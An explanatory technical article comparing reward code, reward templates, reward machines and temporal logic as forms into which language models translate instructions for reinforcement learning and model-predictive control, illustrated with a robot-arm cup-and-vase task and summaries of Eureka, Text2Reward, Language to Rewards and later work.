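# Reward code, reward templates, reward machines or temporal logic: choosing the form into which a language model translates a goal for reinforcement learning

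## What has to be chosen between an instruction and a learning objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the reward function is the rule that computes it. For a long time, engineers wrote this rule by hand for each task, but large language models can now write it from an ordinary English sentence.

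A language model can turn an instruction into a learning objective by writing a Python program, filling in the numbers of a formula that engineers prepared, laying out a small state machine, or writing a formula in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. The kind of formal object it produces is the *target form* of the translation, and an engineer has to pick it before the model translates anything. For example, all four forms can express some version of the instruction "pick up the cup, then put it on the shelf, and never touch the vase" for a robot arm, but the versions differ in ways that matter once a machine optimises them.

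### Rewards, policies and planners

Researchers usually state such a problem as a Markov decision process. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one by five parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, greater than 0 and at most 1. For the robot arm, a state might consist of the joint angles and the positions of the cup, the shelf and the vase, and an action would be a set of motor commands. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards:

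G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.61 if it is 50 steps away and 0.13 if it is 200 steps away. Discounting therefore favours speed, whether or not the person who gave the instruction cares about it. Accordingly, Lee (2026) counts the discount factor as part of the objective in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*.

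A sparse reward for the cup would be 1 when the cup arrives on the shelf and 0 at every other step. This is close to what the person wants, but a robot that starts with random movements may never receive the reward, and then it has nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives graded feedback at most steps. In Lee's example, a mobile robot approaches a docking station, and its reward is minus a weighted sum of the squared position error, the squared velocity and the squared acceleration command. Each small move toward the station improves the reward, but someone has to choose the weights.

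Reward shaping means adding intermediate reward to speed up learning, but it easily changes the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for driving towards the goal, without punishing it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. An engineer could make the same mistake with the cup by giving a reward of 1 for shelving it, which ends the task, and a bonus of 0.1 for each successful grasp. If a grasp and a release take one step each and γ is 0.99, an agent that grasps and releases the cup forever gets a return of about 5, while an agent that finishes after a single grasp gets at most 1.1.

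Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. One assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds to the ordinary reward only the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With Φ = 0.1 while the gripper holds the cup and 0 otherwise, a grasp adds 0.099 to the reward and a release subtracts 0.1, so the agent no longer gains by repeating the loop. In the shaped problem, the best return that the agent can expect after action a in state s equals the old value minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the ranking of the actions does not change, and neither does the best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the decision process. If the original reward function already favours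 the wrong behaviour, potential-based shaping preserves that behaviour too.

Some systems use model-predictive control (MPC) instead of a learned policy. The controller uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to plan a short sequence of actions with high predicted reward, executes the first, measures the new state and plans again. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describe both approaches as ways to solve Markov decision processes, with nearly opposite strengths. Reinforcement learning suits settings that can generate plenty of training data. MPC needs little data but requires a model that an optimiser can handle, and its guarantees about constraints depend on that model.

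Under model predictive control (MPC), a changed objective takes effect at the next planning cycle, while under reinforcement learning it usually requires more training. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) used MPC's quick response to let people watch a robot's motion and correct it in conversation. But a planner that looks one second ahead cannot find a reward ten seconds away, so MPC depends more on dense reward terms or on an estimate of what comes after the planning horizon.

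### What the instruction leaves open

A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about the current state. The cup instruction needs three: *held* (the gripper is holding the cup), *shelved* (the cup rests on the shelf) and *vase* (the robot is touching the vase). A labelling function determines which of them are true. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a function from a transition (s, a, s′) to the set of true propositions. On a real robot, it may be a vision model applied to camera images. A run in which the robot shelves the cup without touching the vase becomes a sequence such as { }, {*held*}, {*held*}, {*shelved*}.

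The instruction leaves open whether the robot may put the cup down on the way, for instance to change its grip, or must hold it until it stands on the shelf. A person carrying out the instruction would hardly notice the difference, but a formal objective has to specify which reading applies, because a run with a stop on the table satisfies the first and violates the second. It must also specify whether the cup has to stay on the shelf or only be there for an instant, whether the ban on touching the vase ends with the task or also covers the arm's swing back, and whether the robot should lift the cup and put it back if it is on the shelf from the start.

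"Never" can be translated as either a prohibition or a penalty. Suppose shelving the cup earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The direct route takes 50 steps and brushes the vase once, halfway; the detour takes 200 steps and avoids the vase. The detour has a return of 0.13. The direct route has a return of 0.61 minus the discounted penalty, so it has the higher return for any penalty below about 0.6. With a penalty of 0.5, a robot behaving optimally would touch the vase every time.

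Toro Icarte and colleagues use a similar task, in which an agent in a grid of offices fetches coffee and delivers it without breaking any decorations. The episode ends with no reward as soon as the agent breaks a decoration, so it can't gain by taking a shortcut through one. This design also has a gap, because if every route to the shelf touched the vase, touching it and standing still would both earn zero, and the reward would give the agent no reason to prefer standing still.

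Some goals also require memory. A Markovian reward, such as a penalty at each step where *vase* is true, depends only on the latest transition. But suppose the robot brushes the vase without moving it and then shelves the cup, and the person wants to give no reward for such a run. At the last step, the joint angles and object positions are the same as in a clean run, so no function of the latest transition can tell the two runs apart, and the reward has to depend on history. The usual remedy is to add the missing memory to the state, here as one bit that records whether the robot has ever touched the vase. A reward machine does this systematically. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that its rewards may depend on history when only the environment state is considered, but are Markovian over pairs of environment state and machine state.

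### Four target forms

- Reward code is a program, usually in Python, that the language model writes freely and that computes the reward from the variables of the simulator. For the cup it might combine the distance from gripper to cup, the distance from cup to shelf and a penalty for contact with the vase.
- A reward template is a formula that engineers wrote in advance, in which the language model sets only weights and target values. An MPC planner then optimises the completed formula.
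- A reward machine is a finite-state machine that moves between the stages of a task as propositions become true, with rewards attached to its transitions. For the cup, one stage would last until *held* and the next until *shelved*, and *vase* would lead from either to a dead end.
- A temporal-logic specification is a formula about whole sequences of states, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Linear temporal logic (LTL) works with true-or-false propositions, while signal temporal logic (STL) adds real-valued signals, time bounds and a measure of how strongly a formula holds.

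The listed forms overlap. The language model in Yu and colleagues' system fills in its template by writing code that calls prepared functions, and programs can convert some logical formulas into reward machines. It is more useful to distinguish the forms by how much freedom the model has when it writes.

### Where the question came from

Roboticists faced a version of this choice long before language models could write any of the four forms. *Translating Structured English to Robot Controllers* (Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2008) describes how to translate a restricted form of English into temporal logic, and then the logic into a controller. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) still cites it.

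*Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) translates commands into reward functions instead. Earlier systems had turned a command into a sequence of robot actions, which often fits only one situation. A reward function leaves the planning to the robot, and the team showed that their commands carried over to new environments and to a robot with different actions. The two traditions overlapped, though. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* describes the 2015 method as machine translation into functions of propositional logic, which also served as the reward.

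*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-designed logic with a neural network that takes a command and a view of the scene and returns a reward. In the paper's example, "go to the fruit bowl", a fruit-bowl detector can serve as the reward in every house, whereas the route differs from house to house. In simulated houses, the learned rewards transferred to new tasks and new houses, where policies learned directly from language did poorly. The method needed ten demonstrations per task and, during training, full knowledge of how the environment behaves. Nobody can read the resulting network as a statement of the goal.

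Large language models removed most of the need for such data, and people can at least inspect what they write. In 2023, Yu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to set reward parameters. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classified 24 studies that combined reinforcement learning with language models, and in four of them the model designed the reward. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes models that fill in a template from systems such as Text2Reward, in which the model writes executable reward code. *T3 Planner* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write STL formulas, which annotators familiar with formal methods then verified, and *RM-VLM* (2026) translates task descriptions into reward machines grounded in vision. Because models can now write all four forms, an engineer has to choose which one to ask for.

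### Where errors enter

Several steps lie between the sentence and the robot's behaviour:

instruction → translation → formal object → grounding in the environment → optimisation → behaviour

A translation error is a mismatch between what the person meant and what the formal object expresses. For instance, the language model might produce a formula in which the ban on touching the vase ends once the cup is on the shelf. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for this kind of error in its benchmark. Writers commonly use "avoid" to mean "always not", but one scenario, a search-and-rescue mission, also has an action named "avoid". A translator that mistakes the action for the operator still produces a well-formed formula.

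A grounding error is a mismatch between what a symbol or variable should mean and what it measures. For example, a formula may be correct, but its symbol *held* may be true whenever the gripper closes within five centimetres of the cup, even if it misses the cup. English and colleagues tested an earlier step, matching a phrase such as "glass for alcoholic beverage" to the environment's own label, in this case a wine glass. Existing systems translated accurately but struggled with this matching. On a robot, a sensor or vision model must then decide whether the condition holds, which can also go wrong.

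Optimisation can fail even when translation and grounding are both correct. The agent may never find a sparse reward, or it may learn a suboptimal policy. For example, one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' learning methods splits the coffee task into parts and trains a separate policy to finish each part as quickly as possible. The agent then walks to the nearest coffee station, even when another would make the whole trip shorter.

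High return with the wrong behaviour suggests a translation or grounding failure. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent earns high reward, or satisfies the specification, without achieving what the person intended. Low return is harder to interpret, because the search may have failed or a grounding error may be keeping *shelved* permanently false. A better optimiser helps with a failed search but does not repair a bad translation or a bad sensor, and it is more likely to find the five-centimetre gap.

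### Four criteria

*Expressiveness* is the range of goals that a form can represent. The cup instruction needs a sequence of steps, a prohibition and perhaps some memory. The instructions in *T3 Planner* also involve deadlines, durations and conditional branches.

*Checkability* is how much a person or a program can establish about the formal object before training starts. English and colleagues, for example, pair each sentence with one run that satisfies the correct formula and one that violates it, so a program can test a candidate translation without a robot.

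*Readability* is whether the person who gave the instruction, who may know neither Python nor logic, can tell if the object matches what they meant. A form can do well on checks but poorly on readability, since a program may prove that a formula is free of contradictions without showing that it is the intended formula.

*Room for exploitable errors* is how far a form allows mistakes that let an optimiser earn high reward without producing the intended result. The vase penalty of 0.5 is such a mistake, and it is easy to make in a form that requires a number for the vase. A formula that forbids contact outright contains no such number, at least until somebody converts it into rewards.

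## How does a language model write a reward as free-form code?

For the cup instruction, reward code that reads its variables from a simulator might look like this:

```python
def compute_reward(self):
    reach = exp(-5 * distance(self.gripper, self.cup))
    carry = exp(-5 * distance(self.cup, self.shelf))
    held = self.is_grasping(self.cup)
    self.was_held = self.was_held or held
    shelved = self.resting_on(self.cup, self.shelf) and not held
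    done = self.was_held and shelved
    vase = self.touching(self.robot, self.vase)
    progress = 1 + carry if self.was_held else reach
    return 0.01 * progress + 5 * done - 3 * vase
```

`reach` and `carry` turn distances into numbers between 0 and 1. When the gripper is half a metre from the cup, `reach` is 0.08, and at ten centimetres it is 0.61. `held`, `shelved` and `vase` are the three propositions of the cup task, which the simulator can compute from contacts. In this version, `shelved` also requires that the gripper has let go.

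`was_held` records whether the robot has grasped the cup yet, which the program needs to enforce the word "then". It is false at the start of each episode and stays true from the first grasp onward. Without it, the arm could shove the cup onto the shelf with its elbow and still collect the full bonus. Like the bit that records contact with the vase, it has to be part of the state that the policy observes. The program lets the robot put the cup down on the way, and forbidding that would require a second variable that records whether the cup has touched the table since the first grasp.

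`progress` gives up to 1 for approaching the cup and, after the first grasp, between 1 and 2 for bringing it to the shelf. The last line adds everything up, and choosing its weights takes some arithmetic. Suppose the episode ends when `done` becomes true and the discount factor is 0.99. An arm that holds the cup just above the shelf forever collects almost 0.02 per step, for a discounted total of about 2. A bonus of 5 therefore makes letting go the better choice, but a bonus of 1 would not. The larger bonus also makes finishing sooner more valuable, so for the same direct route and detour, the vase penalty has to rise from about 0.6, which was enough for a reward of 1, to roughly 2. The program uses 3. The penalty needed would be different in a room with other distances.

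### How Eureka searches for a good program

A first draft of such a program rarely has the right weights. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, therefore had GPT-4 write many drafts and let training decide between them. They state the problem as a search for the reward program R that maximises

F(A(R)),

where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R, and F is a fitness function that scores finished policies. The search runs as follows:

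1. A script cuts out the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes. GPT-4 receives this code and a short description of the task. The rest of the prompt is general advice, for example on scaling the terms, and includes no example rewards for the task.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 programs independently of one another. Some crash, but all of them seldom do: if each had an even chance of crashing, all 16 would fail once in 65,536 attempts. In every environment that the team tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
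3. The system trains one policy on each working program, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation).
4. The fitness function scores the policies, and the program behind the best one survives.
5. The system writes a summary of that program's training run. Because each program has to return its reward terms separately as well as their sum, the summary can list how every term developed during training, next to the fitness score and the length of the episodes.
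6. GPT-4 reads the surviving program and the summary and writes 16 modified versions, which go back to step 3.

The team ran five searches per task. Each search had five rounds of up to 16 training runs, so a task could take 400 training runs. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

The summary in step 5 matters because a fitness score alone doesn't show which reward term to change. In one example, as a simulated humanoid learned to run, its reward for speed rose from about 1 to 204, while its reward for upright posture stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues replaced the summary with the bare fitness score, the average result on the simulator's nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%. Revision also helped, as two rounds of 16 programs gave better rewards than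 a single round of 32.

The search can keep a useful change even when GPT-4's explanation of it is wrong. For a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 added a term that it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. In the published formula, the penalty is zero below a threshold speed of 5 and exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) above it. The penalty is almost 1 just above the threshold, 0.007 at a speed of 5.5, and practically zero at higher speeds. This is close to the opposite of what GPT-4 described, but the score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and the search kept the program.

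Eureka also could not have introduced `was_held` on its own, because its prompt lets the reward function read only variables that already exist in the environment. An engineer would first have to notice that the word "then" in the cup goal requires such a variable, and add it to the simulator.

### What the 2023 result measured

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 types of robot, from a pole balanced on a cart to pairs of five-fingered hands. Its rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised gain of 52%. The normalised score is 0 for a policy trained directly on the fitness function and 1 for a policy trained on the human-written reward. The team capped each task's score at 3 before averaging so that outliers, such as the 11.98 a Eureka program reached on one cabinet-opening task, would not dominate.

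Engineers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka made up to 400 attempts and chose its programs by the same fitness function that later scored them. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 plus a large search could replace much of the trial and error in reward design. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 can turn a sentence into a goal, because people had already done part of that work.

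In Eureka, people had already formalised the goal in the fitness function, F. For a task in which two hands pick up an object and put it into a bucket, F is 1 if the object ends up within 0.2 units of the bucket and 0 otherwise, with no test for picking the object up. If F for the cup were "the cup is within five centimetres of its place on the shelf", Eureka would select a reward program that teaches the arm to sweep the cup past the vase and onto the shelf over one that teaches a careful grasp, if sweeping worked slightly more often. To prevent this, someone would have to write the order of events and the ban on touching the vase into F, which would already formalise most of the instruction.

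In some of the benchmark's tasks, the description contradicts the fitness function. DoorOpenInward is described as closing an open door, but its fitness function counts a run as a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which means the door is open. A reward program that followed the description would therefore score poorly.

Ma and colleagues also tried a version in which a person's comments replace the automatic summary, so the search needs no fitness function. They used it to teach the humanoid to run with a steadier gait, with the language model writing one program per round. The humanoid ran a bit slower, but a large majority of 20 people who had not worked on the project preferred its gait to that of the original Eureka policy.

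### Corrections in words

A month before Eureka, *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system built around such comments. An expert first describes the environment compactly in Python classes, which specify, for example, that the robot has a gripper and that the gripper has a position. GPT-4 receives this description and the instruction, plus, if available, a verified reward program for the most similar earlier task, and writes a single program. The system runs the program and returns any error message to GPT-4 until the code works, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a person watches a video of the robot and says what is wrong, and GPT-4 revises the reward.

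Before anyone gave feedback, policies trained on these rewards matched or beat policies trained on expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The team also taught two simulated robots six new movements, including a backflip, with success rates of at least 94%. No fitness function existed for these movements, so the researchers judged success by watching 100 runs of each.

Feedback helped GPT-4 fix rewards that failed and understand what the user wanted. When GPT-4 had seen an example program, two rounds of comments raised the success rate on stacking one cube on another from zero to nearly one. The same feedback helped much less when it had started without an example, so comments could improve a decent draft more easily than rescue a poor one. When asked to make a four-legged robot lie down, GPT-4 wrote a reward under which the robot lay the wrong way up. The user replied that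 the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next policy did what the user had in mind. Nobody had thought of this condition until they saw the robot violate it, so a fitness function written beforehand would have left it out too.

A person has to review the result after every training run, and each run took between half an hour and ten hours on the harder set of tasks. The person also has to notice the problem. In the cup task, a viewer would probably see the arm hit the vase, but might miss it lightly brushing the vase in one attempt out of thirty.

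Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-4, when given an example, tended to separate the stages of a task with if-else conditions, as `progress` does above. Without an example, it usually added the rewards for all stages together, and training suffered. On a door-opening task, however, GPT-4 did better than the experts. Its program omitted the final stage, in which the robot steadies the door, and this made the task easier to learn. That is an improvement only if the person didn't care whether the door stood still.

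### Letting a model watch the robot

By 2026, models that can interpret images were good enough to take over some of the work of watching what trained policies do. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, June 2026) starts from a defect in Eureka, whose search uses numerical feedback but no images of the robot and so can't distinguish a policy that succeeds in an unwanted way from any other success. In the paper's clearest example, a humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package there, even with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.

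The Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and to write four or eight reward programs per round, for five rounds. After training, GPT-5 looks at images from several runs of each policy, gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score. The agent keeps the program with the best average score. GPT-5 then revises the wording of one subtask if necessary, and the reward code with it.

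In the package task, an early policy moved the box to the target by leaning on it with its torso. Its success rate was 1.0, but its alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour matches the instruction, was only 0.30. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the left-hand and right-hand contact values, so forward motion earned nothing unless both hands were touching the box. By the last round, alignment had reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward.

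| | Alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks: Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks: Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks: human-written reward | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: human-written reward | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the short tabletop tasks, watching the robot made little difference. On the longer humanoid tasks, it raised alignment by about half while success stayed roughly level. In a further test on two tasks, adding the visual analysis to an improved Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Then splitting each task into subtasks added only 0.02 to alignment but raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.0. GPT-4.1 scored the alignment of GPT-5's work, and the two models may overlook the same things because they come from the same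 company.

GPT-5 also receives a formal goal, the environment's success condition, along with the instruction. As with Eureka, memory is restricted because the reward may use only existing variables, although the prompt allows the program to track the current stage in `self.task` if the environment has that variable. Lee and colleagues report that the stages can compete. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from trying to throw it. They suggest giving the policy an explicit indicator of its current subtask, as `was_held` does for the cup.

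*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, October 2026) stores every experiment in a tree, including failed ones, whereas Eureka keeps only the latest surviving program and its summary. Each experiment is stored with its reward program, the trained policy, comments from a video model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the lesson drawn from the result. If a series of changes makes results worse, the search can return to an earlier partial success. Before each new experiment, one instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes a change, a second criticises it, and a third decides what to try.

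All seven test tasks were ways of moving, such as making a four-legged robot trot, canter or crawl sideways like a crab. Three other models rated the results from 1 to 5, and ROOT averaged 4.14, against 3.56 for the best of five rival methods. Human raters preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the movement, so its advantage was close to zero for at least one movement. One trotting policy also worked on a physical robot dog without further training.

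On the three hardest movements, the share of correct leg coordination averaged 51% for the full system, 11% without the record of earlier experiments, and 2% without either the record or the video comments. But a model that watches video may be a poor replacement for the fitness function. A rival method's trotting policy scored 0% on a measure of trotting computed from the simulator, yet the three models gave it 3.94 out of 5. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings cannot establish correct coordination by themselves. A video model that misses a wrong gait might well miss a brief touch of the vase, which a simulator can detect with one line of code. They also leave manipulation and tasks with several stages to future work, so ROOT has not been shown to handle the cup instruction.

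### When the code runs but the robot learns nothing

All of these systems start from an environment that someone else built. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked language models to design the whole decision problem: what the robot observes, what actions it has, what reward it gets and when an episode ends. They used five simulated tasks, with ten attempts per task.

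General coding agents wrote code that ran far more often than code that trained a robot to walk. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote environments that ran without errors in nine of ten attempts on both Ant, a four-legged robot, and Humanoid, but none of them led to a policy that walked. Codex with GPT-5.2 succeeded in four attempts on Ant and one on Humanoid.

One of the failed Ant rewards shows why. Leaving out the penalties, it was

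2.0 × speed × heading × upright + 0.8 × upright + 0.5 × heading + 0.4 × height,

where heading and upright measure how well the robot faces forward and stays level. Suppose that these two factors and the height term range from 0 to 1. A robot that stands still in perfect posture then earns 1.7 per step. A robot that takes its first clumsy steps at half a metre per second, with heading and upright both at 0.6, earns 1.54, and the penalties for swaying and bouncing come on top. Learning to walk begins with a loss. If the speed term stood alone, without the two factors, the same clumsy steps would earn 2.18. The best possible policy under the failed formula probably still runs forward, so the goal itself may be right, but a learner that improves in small steps has little reason to leave its starting pose.

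The failed Humanoid reward had the same structure but heavier penalties, with 8 for ending the episode early and up to 8 more for a low body height. Other failures were grounding errors. In one Ant design, the robot observed its velocity relative to its own body, while the reward used velocity along a fixed direction in the world. The design did not specify how to convert one into the other, so the two stopped matching as soon as the robot turned. Several designs for lifting an object rewarded height only after a yes-or-no grasp test returned true. The cup program has this weakness too, because `carry` contributes nothing to the reward until `is_grasping` has been true at least once.

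Je-Gal and colleagues propose having GPT-5.2 write the design in a fixed order, starting with the objective, then the variables and constraints, and finally the reward, and checking each part before starting the next. This produced successful policies in nine of ten attempts on Ant and four of ten on Humanoid. When the model wrote the parts in parallel instead, successes dropped from four to one on Humanoid, and from nine and four to none on the two robot-arm tasks. In an audit of 60 corrections made through these checks on Humanoid, the share of checklist items that the design satisfied rose from 51% to 75%, but 7% of the items went from satisfied to violated.

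The coding agents in this comparison could revise their code after an error message, but they could not try another reward after seeing how training had gone. Eureka's first drafts also fell short of the human-written rewards, and its later versions overtook them only after several rounds of training and revision.

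## How does a fixed reward template for model-predictive control work?

The robot learned nothing from Claude Code's Ant reward because of how the model had combined the reward's terms. With a reward template, engineers decide in advance how to combine the terms, as Yu and colleagues did for *Language to Rewards*. Ma and colleagues later used that system as a baseline for Eureka.

### The formula

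The template is a sum of separate terms:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each term starts from a residual rᵢ, a quantity that is zero when its part of the task is done. The parameter ψᵢ is the target value. The norm nᵢ turns the residual into a penalty, which is lowest when the residual is zero, and the weight wᵢ determines how much this penalty counts.

For the body height h of a four-legged robot, the residual is h − ψ, where ψ is the target height. If the user tells a robot that stands about 0.3 metres high to sit, the language model might set ψ to 0.1. With a weight of 1 and a squared norm, the reward per step is −0.04 while the robot stands, −0.0025 at a height of 0.15 metres, and 0 at the target. To make the robot stand on its hind legs, the model can set ψ to 0.65, and the same term rewards raising the body to that height.

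The formula comes from MuJoCo MPC, planning software built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. In *Predictive Sampling*, Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022) describe its residuals as "small when the task is solved". For the four-legged robot, Yu and colleagues prepared residuals for the position, orientation and speed of the body and for the position of each foot. For a robot hand on an arm, they prepared five: bring one object close to another, move an object to a position, raise it to a height, rotate it, and open or close a joint such as a drawer. Every term has a weight, and they picked defaults that give the terms roughly equal size. The functions that GPT-4 calls don't take weights as inputs, so the model switches terms on or off and sets their targets.

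### From a sentence to function calls

GPT-4 does the translation in two calls. In the first, it fills in a form written in ordinary English. The form for the hand begins with where the palm should go, with eight options such as the apple or the drawer handle. It then asks which object should be close to which, and has optional lines for rotating, lifting, opening and closing. In the second call, GPT-4 turns the completed form into code. For "turn on the faucet", the main lines are:

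```python
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "faucet_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("faucet", 1)
```

The 1 means fully open. GPT-4's prompt includes a rule against inventing functions and one example, which shows the answer format without teaching any particular task.

Yu and colleagues also tried leaving out the first call. When they asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the open drawer but none for bringing the hand to the handle. This reward stated the goal correctly, but the hand starts some distance away. If none of the short plans that the planner tries moves the drawer, they all get the same score for it. The form prevents this omission because its first line is about the palm. Engineers had therefore put into the form some knowledge of how to do a task, as well as what counts as success.

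### Why the planner wants smooth terms

For the four-legged robot, the planner used iLQG, a method that calculates how changing each motor command would change the total cost. It does this with first and second derivatives, so the norms have to be twice differentiable. A yes-or-no term such as *shelved* is flat almost everywhere, so the planner can't use its derivatives to tell which way to move.

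Contacts between fingers and objects make motion abrupt, and for the hand the team used Predictive Sampling, a method that doesn't need derivatives. It adds random noise to the current plan, simulates the variants and keeps the best one. It can work with a yes-or-no term only if at least one variant happens to satisfy it, so graded terms help here too.

Because the planner replans constantly, a user can direct the robot one sentence at a time. In one demonstration, the user told a robot hand to open a drawer, put an apple inside, let go and move away, and finally close the drawer. GPT-4 wrote new terms after each sentence. The user supplied the order of the steps and decided when each was finished, because the template could not represent either.

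### What the 2023 experiment found

The team tested nine tasks on the simulated four-legged robot and eight on the simulated hand. GPT-4 wrote ten rewards per task, and the team ran each one 50 times. The system handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline called Code-as-Policies, in which GPT-4 called preset skills. The system had a clearly higher success rate than the baseline on 11 tasks and did about as well on the other six. The team's summary measure lets a system write several pieces of code per task and keep the best, so it is better evidence of which tasks a system can do than of how often a first attempt works.

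The baseline also had only three skills for the hand: moving the palm to a point, opening the hand and closing it. Turning a faucet by 90 degrees is hard with these skills, whereas the planner could discover suitable finger movements by itself. Part of the 40-point gap therefore comes from the planner, and the gap would probably shrink if the baseline had better skills.

Yu and colleagues note that engineers have to write a new template for each type of robot body and that the reward cannot change over time. The fixed terms make the system more stable but less flexible, and the team considered designing reliable rewards from scratch an important next step. On a physical arm, the team also had to add a term for slow, steady motion, because the planner found movements that the hardware couldn't perform.

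### The cup instruction as a template

With a squared norm for every term, the cup instruction might become:

| Purpose | Residual | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cup | distance from gripper to cup | 5 |
| Bring the cup to the shelf | distance from cup to its place on the shelf | 5 |
| Stay clear of the vase | max(0, 0.05 m − distance from robot to vase) | 5 |

GPT-4 could have written the first two rows with the 2023 functions if the cup and the shelf were on the list of objects. It could not have written the third, because all the functions for the hand pull something towards a target and none keeps things apart. An engineer would have to notice the missing function and add a residual.

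The word "then" has no counterpart in the table. All three terms apply at every step, and the order comes from physics, since the cup is unlikely to reach the shelf before the gripper reaches the cup. Pushing the cup onto a low shelf would score as well as lifting it. The first row also rewards keeping the gripper next to the cup after the job is done, so nothing encourages the robot to let go and withdraw until somebody sends a new reward, as the user did with the apple.

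### A penalty for touching the vase, or a constraint

The third row is a *soft penalty*, so the planner may let the robot touch the vase if that gains enough reward elsewhere. Suppose the robot is holding the cup 60 centimetres from its place on the shelf, and the planner looks 20 steps ahead. The direct route takes 10 steps and touches the vase during three of them. The detour takes all 20. If the distance to the shelf shrinks evenly on both routes, the second row's penalty totals 5.1 on the direct route and 11.1 on the detour.

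During contact, the vase residual is 0.05 and its square is 0.0025. At a weight of 5, three such steps add a penalty of less than 0.04, which is far smaller than the difference of 6. The planner therefore goes through the vase, and would do so at any weight below about 800.

Much of the problem comes from the unit in which the vase residual is measured. If the engineer divides the residual by 5 centimetres, it equals 1 during contact, and a weight just above 2 is enough. But on a larger table, where all distances and the planning horizon double while the contact still lasts three steps, the necessary weight rises to 16.

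Language models sometimes misjudge the weights when they choose them freely. *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) lets a language model design the whole cost function for a planner. The model sometimes chose weights as unbalanced as 1000 to 1, which made the planner ignore some objectives, so it was told to justify the relative importance of each term and to keep weights typically between 0.1 and 10. For the cup, this range would exclude the most unbalanced choices, but also the weight of 16 needed on the large table.

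A *hard constraint* has no weight. The planner must choose a plan that keeps the required distance from the vase, even if another route would deliver the cup much sooner. But there may be no such plan, for example because someone has just pushed the vase against the gripper. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that the controller then has no command to send and needs a backup controller. Engineers often avoid this by turning the constraint back into a penalty.

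According to *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013), a penalty with a sufficiently large linear part leads to the same behaviour as the hard constraint whenever the controller can meet all constraints. The template's smooth norms can't do this, because a smooth function is flat at its minimum. The first millimetre inside the safety margin adds almost no penalty, so the planner will usually let the robot enter it. The vase stays safe only if the weight is high enough to stop the robot from using up all five centimetres.

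Even a hard constraint usually applies only at separate points in time, and *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems* (2023) notes that the real motion may violate it between them. A gripper moving at one metre per second covers ten centimetres between checks a tenth of a second apart. It could be five centimetres in front of the vase's neck at one check and five centimetres behind it at the next, meeting a three-centimetre minimum distance both times but hitting the neck in between.

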